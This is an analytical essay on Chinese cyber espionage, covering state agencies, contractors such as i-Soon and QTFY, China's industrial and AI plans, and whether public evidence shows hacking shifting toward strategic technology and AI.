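# The shift in Chinese cyber espionage toward strategic technology and AI

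## Chinese cyber espionage, the industrial plans and the public evidence

Cyber espionage means secretly entering computer systems to collect information, rather than to damage them or extort money from their owners. Chinese state agencies, and private companies working for them, have used it against foreign governments and businesses since at least the 2000s. Many Western officials and security firms believe the targets have shifted from commercial secrets of almost any kind to the technologies in Beijing's industrial plans, and now to artificial intelligence. Have the targets really changed in this way, and is AI now among the main ones?

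The early cases hit a broad range of industries. In 2010 Google announced that intruders in China had stolen part of its source code, in a campaign (Operation Aurora) that also hit several dozen other companies, from the chipmaker Intel to the bank Morgan Stanley. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes both that campaign and another from the same years, in which hackers broke into US oil companies looking for bid information and possible drilling sites.

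An AI company's most valuable files include model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Outsiders can also obtain some AI know-how without hacking, through employees or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### The agencies and their contractors

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian foreign intelligence service. The government created it in 1983 by merging several bodies, including parts of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. The MSS has a headquarters, provincial departments and municipal bureaus, and the provincial departments appear repeatedly in the public record. ITIF connects the Jiangsu department with the targeting of US aerospace technology. In 2021 US prosecutors charged people associated with the Hainan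 department over intrusions into organisations including defence contractors, an airline and an aircraft servicing company.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has hacking units of its own. The best known is Unit 61398, which belonged to the Third Department of the PLA's General Staff when the United States indicted five of the unit's officers in 2014. At the end of 2015 the PLA set up a Strategic Support Force that took in its hacking units, and in 2024 it dissolved that force and created a separate Cyberspace Force.

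Both services also hire contractors, private Chinese companies that hack for state agencies or supply them with tools. Xu Zewei worked for Shanghai Powerock Network while, according to ITIF, taking direction from the MSS's Shanghai bureau. Italian police arrested him in July 2025 at the request of the United States. A 2017 law requires all Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work, so a company has little legal ground to refuse a request for help.

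However, contractors do not always wait for a request. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Joseph Lin (2026) pointed to American prosecutions in which the accused had hacked both at state direction and on their own initiative, then sold the data or the access to several state customers. Lin, who runs a US technology company, warned against treating all Chinese hacking as if it fitted one bureaucratic model. According to Lin, the MSS tends towards foreign intelligence and long, quiet access to networks, while the police ministry's hacking has more to do with domestic control and pursuing critics abroad, and the PLA's with military modernisation and logistics.

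A theft from a chip company does not by itself show Beijing's priorities. Beijing may have ordered it, a provincial office may have proposed it, or a contractor may have guessed that the files would sell. Investigators often cannot tell which, so many reports use the looser label "China-linked", meaning that the hackers were in China or working for it, but nobody has proved which agency gave the order.

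### The plans and the technologies they name

The government has published its technological ambitions for forty years, and the claim that hackers follow the plans depends on what is in them.

The series begins with the 863 Program, named after the year and month of its creation, March 1986. According to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, four scientists proposed it in response to the global technology race, and Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, approved it personally. It covered seven fields, which China Daily's *863计划 863 Program* (2009) lists as biology, information technology, astronautics, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. *High and New Technology* (2001), from the Chinese education and research network CERNET, adds ocean technology and describes the programme as China's first plan of its length to combine military and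 civilian production. The programme ran for three decades. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2016) reported that the government then merged it with other research schemes into a single national programme.

Twenty years after the 863 Program, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*, which set out 11 priority areas, 68 priority topics within them, 27 frontier technologies and 16 major special projects. The special projects are the most relevant to espionage. According to the National Research Council's *China's Medium- and Long-Term Plan* (2012), they include high-end chips and basic software, the manufacture of very large integrated circuits, large aircraft, new drugs and nuclear reactors. The State Council named only 13 of the 16, and the National Research Council presumes the other three are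 military.

The 2006 plan aimed to cut China's dependence on imported technology to 30% or below by 2020 because, in areas critical to the economy and to security, "core technologies cannot be purchased". One method it recommended was "re-innovation", in which Chinese firms would absorb imported technology and then improve on it. In context, the term refers to equipment and technology that China had imported, and the complaint was that Chinese firms bought it and learned too little from it. Foreign critics have often read the term as a licence to steal. The plan has no separate heading for artificial intelligence. The frontier technologies it lists in computing are intelligent sensing, self-organising networks and virtual reality.

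The best-known of the plans is the State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015), a ten-year programme for manufacturing. Its starting point is again a weakness: Chinese industry was "large but not strong", and for core technologies and high-end equipment it depended heavily on other countries. The plan has ten sectors:

- new-generation information technology, including chips, communications equipment, operating systems and industrial software
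- computer-controlled machine tools and robots
- aviation and aerospace equipment, including large aircraft and their engines
- offshore engineering equipment and high-tech ships
- advanced rail equipment
- energy-saving and new-energy vehicles
- electrical power equipment
- agricultural machinery
- new materials
- biotechnology, pharmaceuticals and high-performance medical devices

Made in China 2025 came with market-share targets. Chinese firms were to meet 80% of domestic demand for high-performance computers and mobile devices, for instance, and 70% for industrial robots, according to *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research arm. AI is not one of the plan's ten sectors. The closest reference in the information technology entry is a passing mention of neural networks, alongside quantum computing,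 under communications equipment.

Two years later, the State Council issued a plan specifically for AI, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory, lead the world in some technologies and applications, and have a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also lists what China lacked, which was largely what American companies had: major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips.

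AI then entered the five-year plans, the main economic programmes of the Chinese state. The 14th, for 2021 to 2025, called for advances in seven fields of science and technology. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the plan, lists them as AI, quantum technology, semiconductors, brain-inspired technologies, genetics and biotechnology, clinical medicine, and the exploration of deep space, the deep earth, the deep sea and the poles. AI comes first in the plan's box of frontier projects. In Pekingnology's *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035*, the AI entry calls for theoretical breakthroughs, specialised chips and open-source platforms for building models.

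The 15th Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030. China's legislature adopted it on 12 March 2026, according to China Briefing. The government published the outline the next day, according to *China's 15th Five-Year Plan highlights digital intelligence and human development* (2026) by the state broadcaster CGTN. The draft had already mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*.

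Much of the AI material concerns ordinary uses in schools, clinics, farms and government offices, under the slogan "AI+", so the technical passages are more informative than a count of mentions. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English text, commits the government to developing high-performance AI chips and the basic software to run them, studying the construction of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, finding more efficient ways to train and run models, and exploring "pathways towards general AI". The 2021 plan already included special chips among its goals. The 2026 plan adds an attempt to cover the whole chain, from chips to computing centres, models and applications, and to coordinate the work along it.

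Chips also get the strongest language in the document. The government promises "unconventional measures" to force decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. A separate box specifies better advanced manufacturing processes, chipmaking equipment and materials, fast processors and dense memory. The Congressional Research Service finds that China has built up a market in older generations of chips but lags in advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and still relies on foreign manufacturing equipment. It finds that China also depends on foreign firms for other products, including jet engines, machine tools, medical devices and industrial software.

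Military-civil fusion is the policy of moving technology, talent and resources in both directions between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Hu Jintao, then president, first spoke of it in 2007, and according to ITIF, the leadership made it a national strategy in 2014. Because of this policy, technology that hackers steal from a civilian company may reach the military, and an intrusion carried out for the army may also serve an industrial plan.

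The claimed shift is easier to test for AI than for the other technologies, because AI's rank in the plans rose steeply and at a known date. Biotechnology, space and new materials have been on the lists since 1986, and large aircraft and chips have been national projects since 2006. A theft of aircraft designs in 2012 would therefore fit the 2006 plan just as well as a theft in 2017 would fit Made in China 2025, and neither would show that hackers had changed direction. If hackers follow the plans, intrusions at AI companies should become more common some time after 2017. Such an increase could also have another explanation, since AI companies became far more valuable over the same years and would have attracted spies even from a country with no plan.

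The plans are also economic documents, so linking them to the hackers requires other evidence. Companies and local officials learn from a public plan what Beijing will fund. Collection priorities, the subjects on which an intelligence service has been told or has chosen to gather information, are normally secret. The 2026 plan even includes a promise to strengthen the protection of intellectual property, though that is weak evidence about what the MSS does.

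### What the public evidence can show

Public evidence of Chinese cyber espionage has to come from advisories, indictments, security firms' reports, and leaks. The Chinese government routinely rejects the accusations in all of them.

In August 2025, agencies of several countries issued an advisory, a public warning that describes an actor's methods and targets so that others can defend themselves. The advisory, which Lin cites, warned that Chinese state actors were targeting telecommunications, government, transport, lodging and military-infrastructure networks around the world. Agencies can draw on classified intelligence and victims' accounts, so their judgment of who was responsible deserves some weight, but readers cannot check it because the intelligence is secret. Agencies also rarely name victims in advisories or say which files the intruders took, and a list of five sectors does not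 show how many of the intrusions hit each one.

The same is true of the broader assessments that intelligence agencies publish. Lin reports that US agencies judge that China is pursuing AI leadership by "licit and illicit" means, including cyber operations. The agencies have access to secret information and refer directly to AI, but their assessment does not list victims.

Indictments, which are formal criminal accusations, are much more specific. Prosecutors usually give names, dates and victims, and sometimes list the stolen files. The 2014 case against the Unit 61398 officers concerned technology from the nuclear company Westinghouse, business information from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, and the aluminium company Alcoa's internal discussions about a partnership with a Chinese state-owned firm. But these remain allegations until a court has tested them, and most of the accused hackers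 are in China, out of reach of American courts. Indictments also come late. The Hainan charges of 2021 covered hacking between 2011 and 2018, so counting cases by year of indictment would date that campaign at least three years too late. Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring, and may hold one back to protect a source or a diplomatic negotiation.

Security firms publish faster and more often. They investigate break-ins for paying customers and monitor the traffic that their products record, which lets them follow one group of hackers across many victims and count intrusions over time. McAfee, for example, uncovered the campaign against the oil companies and named it Night Dragon. The firms' counts are the closest thing to a trend line, but they depend on who the customers are. A firm that signs up several AI laboratories will start to see attacks on AI laboratories. A falling count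 is also hard to interpret. When FireEye recorded a steep drop in Chinese intrusions in the mid-2010s, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by ITIF, cautioned that the hackers might have become stealthier. Firms also have a commercial interest in alarming findings, although a reputation for false ones would drive customers away.

Leaks are the rarest kind of public evidence. When a contractor's internal files become public, as i-Soon's did in 2024, outsiders can read what the people who did the work wrote about clients, prices and targets. No other public source comes as close to showing who ordered what. However, a leak covers one company and usually only some of its files. Somebody chose what to release, and part of the material may be sales talk, in which a contractor has an incentive to exaggerate what it can access.

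The public evidence covers only thefts that a victim, agency or leaker discovered. The most careful hackers presumably leave the fewest traces, so their thefts are the most likely to be missing.

Much of the disagreement about Chinese hacking comes from failing to separate four questions: what the hackers targeted, what they took, who ordered it, and who benefited. In the case of Night Dragon, some of these are easier to answer than others. The hackers targeted oil companies, seeking bid data and possible drilling sites, and information was flowing from at least one company's computer to China. ITIF cites press reporting that China's exact role was unknown. Nobody has shown publicly which company, if any, used the data in a bid.

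The evidence tends to be strongest on who was targeted, weaker on what was taken and weakest on who gave the order. A victim can often establish that somebody broke in, which confirms that it was a target. Learning what was taken is harder because intruders may delete the logs and a company may prefer not to disclose its losses. Investigators generally need intelligence from inside China, a leak or a defendant who talks to learn who gave the order.

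The benefit is the hardest part to trace, but it helps distinguish commercial theft from the security espionage that governments everywhere conduct. The pledge that the American and Chinese presidents exchanged in 2015 concerned only the theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. American law draws a related line by defining economic espionage as the theft of a trade secret to benefit a foreign government or a body that it controls. A prosecutor has to prove that the thief intended or knew of that benefit, but not that anyone in China ever used the secret.

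A successful Chinese product is also not proof of espionage, because Chinese firms have many other ways to get foreign technology. The Congressional Research Service lists intellectual property theft among the tactics that Made in China 2025 has encouraged, but it also describes state-funded takeovers of foreign companies, licences, compulsory joint ventures and the hiring of foreign experts. For example, suppliers to Boeing and Airbus entered partnerships with Chinese state firms to develop China's C919 airliner and transferred technology to them, so a resemblance between a Chinese part and a Western one could come from a contract as easily as from a hack.

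## The view that hacking follows China's industrial plans

The fullest official statement of this view is *Findings of the Investigation into China's Acts, Policies, and Practices Related to Technology Transfer, Intellectual Property, and Innovation*, published in March 2018 by the Office of the US Trade Representative, the agency that runs American trade policy. It is usually called the Section 301 report, after the part of US trade law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. The report covers four ways China obtained American technology: pressure on foreign companies operating in China, one-sided licensing rules, state-backed purchases of American firms, and hacking.

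The office argued that hacking belonged with the other three because it served the same policy, in which Beijing decided which technologies the country needed and then used whichever method could obtain them. According to the chapter on cyber intrusions, the Chinese government had conducted and supported hacking of American companies for more than a decade, obtaining trade secrets, technical data, negotiating positions and internal emails. The office was building a case for tariffs, which followed within months, and some of its evidence came from unpublished government information.

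Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, made the same connection in a speech in January 2022. He said Beijing used Made in China 2025 to identify the technologies it wanted and then used every tool it had to steal them. US intelligence agencies had made a more limited claim in their 2019 public threat assessment. They judged that Beijing would authorise hacking against important American technology sectors when it served a major security or economic goal that China could not reach by other means. If the agencies are right, hackers should concentrate on the technologies in a plan that China has been unable to buy, license or develop itself.

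Some security firms reached similar conclusions from the intrusions they investigated. In 2019 FireEye found that the espionage targets of APT41, a China-linked group that hacked both for the state and for its own profit, generally aligned with China's five-year plans. FireEye inferred this from the victims' industries, such as healthcare and high technology, without seeing any orders given to the group.

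By 2026 the view had become part of a broader one. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lin described industrial policy, intelligence work and military modernisation as reinforcing one another. Lin put economic and technological advantage first among four things Beijing wants from hacking. The other three are foreign intelligence, access to American infrastructure useful in a war, and leverage in a crisis. Lin therefore does not expect every intrusion to match an industrial plan. Lin thinks the hackers known as Volt Typhoon, who stayed inside critical infrastructure networks for long periods, wanted to be able to disrupt those networks later.

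### From a plan to a product

As an explanation of technology theft, the view amounts to a chain of five steps:

1. A state plan names a technology.
2. A Chinese company or laboratory lacks it.
3. An intelligence bureau or a contractor is given the job of obtaining it.
4. Hackers break into an organisation that has it.
5. A Chinese product later draws on what they took.

The first two steps are usually well documented, because the plans are public and Chinese officials, engineers and newspapers often discuss what the country cannot make. The break-in is often documented too, but the order and the later use of the material are usually inferred.

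When a victim's technology matches one of China's industrial plans, analysts often infer that the intrusion was ordered. This is reasonable in an investigation, where the match is one clue among several, but it is circular to then count the same intrusion as proof that hackers follow the plans. Testing the view requires at least some cases with evidence of an order other than the match.

The public record tends to show a fairly specific need, victim and set of files, but not an order to steal them. One example is the theft from Westinghouse, part of the 2014 indictment of PLA officers. China's 2006 plan listed advanced nuclear reactors among its special projects. China had no modern design of its own at the time, and agreed in 2007 to buy four of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactors. American prosecutors allege that in 2010, while Westinghouse was negotiating with a Chinese state company, one of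 the officers stole specifications for the pipes, the pipe supports and the routing of pipes through the plant buildings. The indictment does not reproduce an order for those files.

Chinese engineers later developed a larger reactor, the CAP1400, from the AP1000. This does not show that anyone used the stolen specifications, because Westinghouse had agreed to transfer much of the AP1000 technology as part of the sale. The theft may have saved money or time on details that the contract left out, helped the state company in the negotiations, or made no difference.

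### The technologies China could not make

People who hold this view see a motive for hacking in the 2006 plan's policy of re-innovation, which the Section 301 report divides into four stages: introduce, digest, absorb and re-innovate. Chinese companies first acquire a foreign technology. The state and industry then analyse it and share what they learn, develop products with it, often with state funding, and finally improve on it until the products can compete abroad. The Trade Representative's office noted that the ways to introduce technology described in Chinese policy documents included licences, imports, investment and the collection of market intelligence by state bodies.

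Hacking would fit easily into the first stage, and the other three would help China put stolen designs to use. Drawings are of little use without engineers who can interpret them and a factory that can make the part, and the policy pays for both. But China would need the same engineers and factories to use a licensed design or an imported machine. The policy therefore shows that China had the means and a reason to use stolen technology, but it is weaker evidence that the state planned to steal it.

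A hacker or an analyst also cannot tell which company to look at from a plan that calls for progress in "new materials". A series in *Science and Technology Daily*, a government-run Chinese newspaper, was far more specific. According to The Register's *Revealed the semi secret list of techs*, the newspaper published 35 articles between April and July 2018, each on a "chokepoint", a technology for which China depended on foreign suppliers. In the month the series began, the United States banned American companies from selling components to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that could not make its products without them.

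CSET, which introduced the series to readers outside China, found that the articles named foreign suppliers and discussed what would happen if they cut China off. This was unusual because Chinese policy documents often complain that "key and core technologies" are "controlled by others" but rarely identify the technologies or who controls them. The most acute dependencies were in high-end electronic components and special steel alloys, where one or a handful of companies dominated the market. The suppliers were in the United States, Japan and Europe, according to CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*.

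The subjects include the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used in that process), aircraft engine housings, steel for landing gear and the main bearings of tunnelling machines. No article is specifically about AI. The closest, on "core algorithms", is about the software that controls industrial robots.

The series offers an unusually good way to check for matches, because an intrusion at one of the few companies that make a listed component is much harder to explain by chance than an intrusion somewhere in the electronics industry. But journalists and the experts they interviewed compiled the list, and nobody has shown publicly that an intelligence service used it. The articles listed reverse engineering among the ways China was catching up, along with doing its own research and buying companies. Reverse engineering means working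 out how a product was made by studying it, which an engineer can often do with a legally bought machine.

CSET also reports that many Chinese firms, including state-owned ones, put their brands and profits ahead of Beijing's industrial policy. They bought important components abroad because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. A firm that can buy a part has little reason to seek a stolen design for it, at least until a foreign government bans the sale. Chinese universities also made breakthroughs that never became commercial products, and the same could happen to stolen research.

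### How a need could reach the hackers

Even a precise and urgent need must reach someone who can break into a network. The most direct route would be a formal request, and the Section 301 report contains the strongest official claim that this route existed. According to the Trade Representative's office, Chinese intelligence services passed information from intrusions to state-owned companies through a process with "a formal request and feedback loop" and a classified communication system. As an example, the office said the state oil company CNOOC had asked the intelligence services for information about several American oil and gas companies and about shale gas technology.

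If the account is accurate, a company said what it wanted and an intelligence service collected it, a link that analysts usually have to infer. But readers cannot examine the requests. The example also shows how a company could have set the hackers' targets with little influence from an industrial plan. The 2006 programme did include a special project on large oil and gas fields, but an oil company negotiating with American rivals would have wanted this information anyway.

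The 2014 indictment also alleges that a Chinese state-owned company hired the PLA's Unit 61398 for commercial work, building a "secret" database of corporate intelligence about the iron and steel industry. The company was in trade disputes with some of the American companies that the unit's officers had allegedly hacked. The allegation describes a business relationship between the hackers and a likely beneficiary, which is rare in the public record, although steelmaking was not a new technology.

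Provincial bureaus of the MSS are another possible route. In July 2022 Wray told business leaders in London that regional bureaus of the ministry were picking out Western companies whose innovations they wanted to copy, in fields from aviation to AI and pharmaceuticals. A bureau has reason to help local industry because it works alongside provincial leaders who want their factories to do well, and its officers can meet the engineers who need the technology. The jet-engine prosecutions, which involve the Jiangsu bureau, are the best-known example. But a bureau may specialise for other reasons, such as its officers' existing contacts, and a bureau near an aircraft factory may be acting on instructions from Beijing.

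University staff know which problems are holding up their research, so they could state technical requirements more precisely than an intelligence officer could. The public evidence, however, shows universities helping hackers in other ways. In the Hainan case of 2021, prosecutors alleged that universities helped the MSS find and recruit hackers and linguists, and that staff at one university helped run a front company, including its payroll. These allegations suggest close contact between academics and hackers, but they do not show that a professor asked for particular files.

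Contractors may not need a request, since some hack first and look for a buyer afterwards. According to the US Justice Department's 2025 charges against employees of i-Soon, one of the cases Lin cites, the company sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police ministry, and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Such contractors could use a published plan as a guide to demand. One who reads that the state is about to spend heavily on chips can guess that somebody will pay for chip designs.

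The i-Soon charges, however, give little evidence of a market for industrial secrets. The victims that prosecutors described were mainly critics of the Chinese government, a religious organisation, news outlets and government bodies, including foreign ministries in Asia. The files interested security officials, who were also the customers. A second case from 2025, against two hackers linked to a group called APT27, fits the theory better. Prosecutors alleged that they hacked for profit, and their victims included American technology companies, defence contractors and universities.

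The size of the Chinese effort makes it more plausible that several of these routes operate at once. Wray told a congressional committee in 2024 that China's hacking programme was larger than those of all other major nations combined, and that its hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least fifty to one even if every FBI cyber specialist worked only on China. Lin, who quotes these figures, puts less weight on the exact ratio than on China's capacity to run separate campaigns for separate purposes in parallel. But a programme of that size hits so many companies that many of its targets would match the plans by chance.

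### What the view predicts

Made in China 2025 covers so much of advanced manufacturing that almost any technology company falls into one of its ten sectors, so a victim's sector alone cannot test whether hacking follows the plan. If it does, hackers should look for a particular component, process or body of research that China lacked at the time, and they should take technical files. If intruders at an aerospace company copy only the emails of executives who deal with the Pentagon, the case looks more like traditional espionage than industrial policy.

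A second test is whether hackers' interest in a technology rises after a plan gives it a higher priority, and rises faster than their interest in technologies whose priority has not changed. This test cannot be exact, because officials know what is in a plan before they publish it and an intrusion can take months to prepare. A sudden loss of supply is easier to date. If a foreign government bans the sale of a machine that China cannot make, hackers should take more interest in the companies that make it, and less in those whose products Chinese firms can still buy.

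If the view is right, investigators should also be able to identify who benefited. In a strong case, they would find a Chinese company or institute that was working on the same problem at the time of the theft, had some connection with the hackers, and later made progress that its own research and foreign partnerships do not easily explain. Few cases are likely to meet all these conditions, because a company that used stolen designs would have good reason to hide it. But if investigators repeatedly found good technical matches and no plausible user, the view would look weaker.

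Finally, if the view is right, Chinese hackers should be paying more attention to AI and looking for model weights, training code, chip designs and the methods that Chinese laboratories lack. They should also be turning towards AI companies more than other countries' hackers are, a difference that the companies' rising value alone would not explain.

Lin's account of how stolen data helps AI makes this prediction harder to test. Lin argues that China can train and refine its models on stolen source code, labelled data, specialised collections of text, test sets and operational records. Lin also says US intelligence agencies believe Beijing regards genetic data as a strategic resource. Hackers could therefore target a hospital, a factory or a logistics company to get data for AI. That may well be true, but almost any large theft of data would fit this explanation. A clearer test is whether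 hackers targeted the companies and laboratories that build AI and tried to take the technology itself.

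## The view that the shift is overstated

There are three independent arguments against the claim that Chinese hacking has shifted towards strategic technology. The first is that most of the Chinese hacking that becomes public still serves political, military or police purposes. The second is that stolen technology is hard to turn into a working product, so a theft may benefit China less than it seems to. The third comes from China's government, which denies the accusations and says the United States hacks Chinese institutions.

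### i-Soon and its customers

The best inside view of a Chinese hacking contractor supports the first argument. On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user posted more than 570 files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company with about 70 employees, on the software-sharing site GitHub. They included price lists, contract records, employees' chats and screenshots of what looked like stolen data. According to *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, a study by the French security firm HarfangLab, i-Soon offered to break into a victim's network, copy the data, or analyse it and write up the results for the client.

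*The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a series by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, describes how i-Soon sorted its customers into police, state security, military and private business. Most of the contracts were with branches of the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. A few were for the Ministry of State Security, and i-Soon also did some work for a military branch in Yunnan province. Some of its marketing offered "counterterrorism" services, apparently to officials who monitor ethnic minorities in Xinjiang and Tibet.

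Its foreign targets were largely governments. Dakota Cary, a China analyst at the security firm SentinelOne, counted 14 of them in one spreadsheet, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria, according to PBS's *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike*. The hackers also targeted Taiwan's health ministry to learn how many Covid-19 cases the island had in early 2021. Cary thought much of the foreign targeting reflected domestic security priorities.

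i-Soon's prices were modest. It charged $55,000 to hack Vietnam's economy ministry. A local government in southwest China paid less than $15,000 for access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police, according to the Star Tribune, while a collection of personal information behind accounts on platforms such as Telegram and Facebook cost $278,000. Customers could also buy tools to do the work themselves for 30,000 to 800,000 yuan, roughly €3,500 to €103,000.

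None of this resembles a request to steal industrial designs, such as drawings of jet engines. The BfV also found no sign of German victims in the files, although German companies make many of the machine tools, vehicles and industrial machines that Made in China 2025 covers. If industrial plans guided most Chinese hacking, one might expect at least a few German manufacturers to appear as victims in ten years of a contractor's records.

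However, i-Soon was a small company that worked mainly for the police, who have little use for machine tools. Cary told The Record that the police ministry probably relies on contractors because it is less likely to have skilled hackers of its own. A leak from a contractor to the MSS's Jiangsu bureau, which ITIF connects with aerospace targets, might show different targets.

Although the leak seems to undermine the theory, it also supports part of it. HarfangLab found that provincial bodies commissioned much of the work and that contractors sometimes hacked without being asked. In one chat, employees discussed how the police ministry passed software flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, to Jiangsu and probably to other "strong provinces". A provincial bureau that wanted industrial secrets could have used the same arrangements.

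The leaked i-Soon files are probably genuine. Employees who spoke to the Associated Press did not dispute them, and outside researchers matched some of them to known hacking campaigns. But HarfangLab warned that the leaker may have removed or altered documents, and that many of the files are sales material and may contain exaggerations.

### The charges of March 2025

A year after the leak, the US government charged 12 people, two of them Chinese officials. Axios's *U.S. indicts Chinese hackers in sweeping cyber espionage case* describes two indictments. The one against i-Soon's staff lists as victims both critics of the Chinese government and American government bodies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Commerce Department and the New York State Assembly. A state research university is the only victim on Axios's list that obviously produces technology.

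The other indictment concerns two hackers linked to APT27, also known as Silk Typhoon, a group that investigators also connect with a 2024 breach of the US Treasury. The two allegedly hacked technology and defence contractors that worked for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. Their other victims included a university health system, a defence policy think tank and a law firm with hundreds of corporate and intellectual property lawyers.

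Such a law firm holds trade secrets from many companies, so it would be an efficient place to steal technology. It may also hold information about sanctions, lawsuits and planned takeovers, which a government would want for other reasons. The defence contractors' files could also serve either purpose, since they could help China copy a weapon or defeat it in a war. The Silk Typhoon case is therefore weaker evidence for the sceptics than the i-Soon case.

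### QTFY and the corrected announcement

The case of QTFY, a group the United States exposed in August 2026, shows that official statements can easily blur the difference between targeting and theft. On 26 August the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains behind two of the group's hacking systems. It said QTFY's members worked for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a private company in Nanjing.

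The evidence about who the company worked for is stronger than in many cases. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI, the NSA and the US military cyber unit CNMF, links the company to two MSS units. One of these, in Guangxi, had also signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. Former PLA members at the company used their old connections to win contracts. The news site The Bureau, describing the FBI's sworn affidavit, reports that the MSS had paid the company and that investigators took the payments as a sign that it hacked for Beijing. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) also names the PLA as a customer.

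One of the two systems, QScan, searched the internet for vulnerable equipment and could try more than 200 exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. It processed over two million tasks on a single day in 2024. The other, QTRouter, hid the hackers' location by sending their traffic through rented servers and hijacked household devices. QTFY sold other operators access to these systems, so some of the targets may have been theirs rather than its own.

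The advisory lists 23 dated episodes from May 2018 to June 2026, and the agencies call the list a sample. In February 2024, the hackers tried and failed to break into an American semiconductor company. In April 2025, they exploited a flaw in file-transfer software at an American biotechnology company. The list mentions no AI companies. Most of the episodes with an identified victim involve government departments, hospitals, utilities, telecoms companies or election systems.

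The largest known theft took place in May 2024, when the group exploited a newly disclosed flaw in a widely used security gateway to take data from more than 300 organisations in the United States and elsewhere, including defence contractors, financial institutions and universities. According to The Bureau's account of the affidavit, the hackers took server settings and user-account information. These files could help them get further into a network, but they are not designs or research.

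This pattern fits neither side's theory very well. QTFY scanned huge numbers of organisations and attacked those that had not fixed a particular flaw, so its victims partly reflect who was slow to update their software. According to Uren, the group stored almost a decade of scanning results, which it could search when it wanted a particular victim. It may therefore have chosen victims long after scanning them, and the advisory gives little information about those choices.

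The Justice Department corrected its announcement two days after issuing it, according to *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026). The original had listed NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, the Department of Energy and three other government bodies "among the victims", which the new version changed to targets. The department said its affidavit had made clear that "all were targeted but only some were compromised".

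NASA, for example, had already fixed the flaw that the hackers tried to exploit, and the attempt on the Senate also failed. But the affidavit describes successful break-ins in September 2024 at three Energy Department national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and a maker of security devices. The laboratories carry out advanced research, so the hackers may have been after technology there, but none of these accounts identifies any research that they took.

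Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, points out that federal agencies are targeted almost routinely. An analyst who used the department's first announcement to count Chinese hacks would have recorded several break-ins that did not happen. The same error could occur with a list of technology companies.

### Government targets in late 2026

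Reports from autumn 2026 also describe mostly government targets. In late September the security firm Cisco Talos reported on a China-linked campaign against 16 organisations, most of them government bodies, in eight Asian countries, including Taiwan, India and the Philippines. Greig (2026) reports in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* that the company found about 350 compromised devices and concluded that the hackers wanted intelligence.

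In early December, US officials suspected China-linked hackers of intrusions involving the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Officials believed the intruders had used ARTEX, an AI-powered security tool, according to *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026). In this case, AI was a means of breaking in, and the agencies were traditional espionage targets. Headlines that connect China, hacking and AI are often about hackers using AI rather than stealing AI technology.

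Together these cases make it hard to argue that Chinese hacking as a whole has moved to strategic technology, but few careful supporters of the industrial-plan view argue this. Lin, for instance, expects different campaigns to pursue different aims at the same time. The MSS could step up technology theft while the police ministry's contractors kept reading dissidents' email.

Publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because government agencies have good reason to warn hospitals and power companies about attacks, while a manufacturer whose designs are stolen may tell no one. Sceptics can fairly reply that nobody should assume there are many hidden thefts just because the known ones do not fit the theory.

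A more useful comparison would cover only the hacking of companies and laboratories, and measure whether it moved towards the technologies in the plans. The number of attacks on governments has little bearing on that.

### How hard it is to use stolen technology

Even a successful theft may be of little use. In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay questioned whether China could understand stolen data well enough to use it, especially for the most advanced products, where American companies were strongest.

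Hackers often copy files in bulk, so somebody has to find the important ones and get them to an engineer working on the same problem. The engineer has to understand them without being able to question the people who wrote them, and then needs materials, equipment and suppliers to make the product. Secrecy makes all of this harder, because an intelligence service may not want to tell a factory where a drawing came from, or to share the drawing widely enough for the right person to see it.

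The i-Soon files contain some evidence of a bottleneck early in this process. HarfangLab concluded that the company's main difficulty was processing the data it collected, rather than breaking in. i-Soon sold a platform that searched stolen email, mapped who wrote to whom and looked for words such as "password". i-Soon advertised that the platform used "deep learning", a form of AI, to classify messages automatically. HarfangLab reasoned that a company would build such a product only if it had more data than its staff could read.

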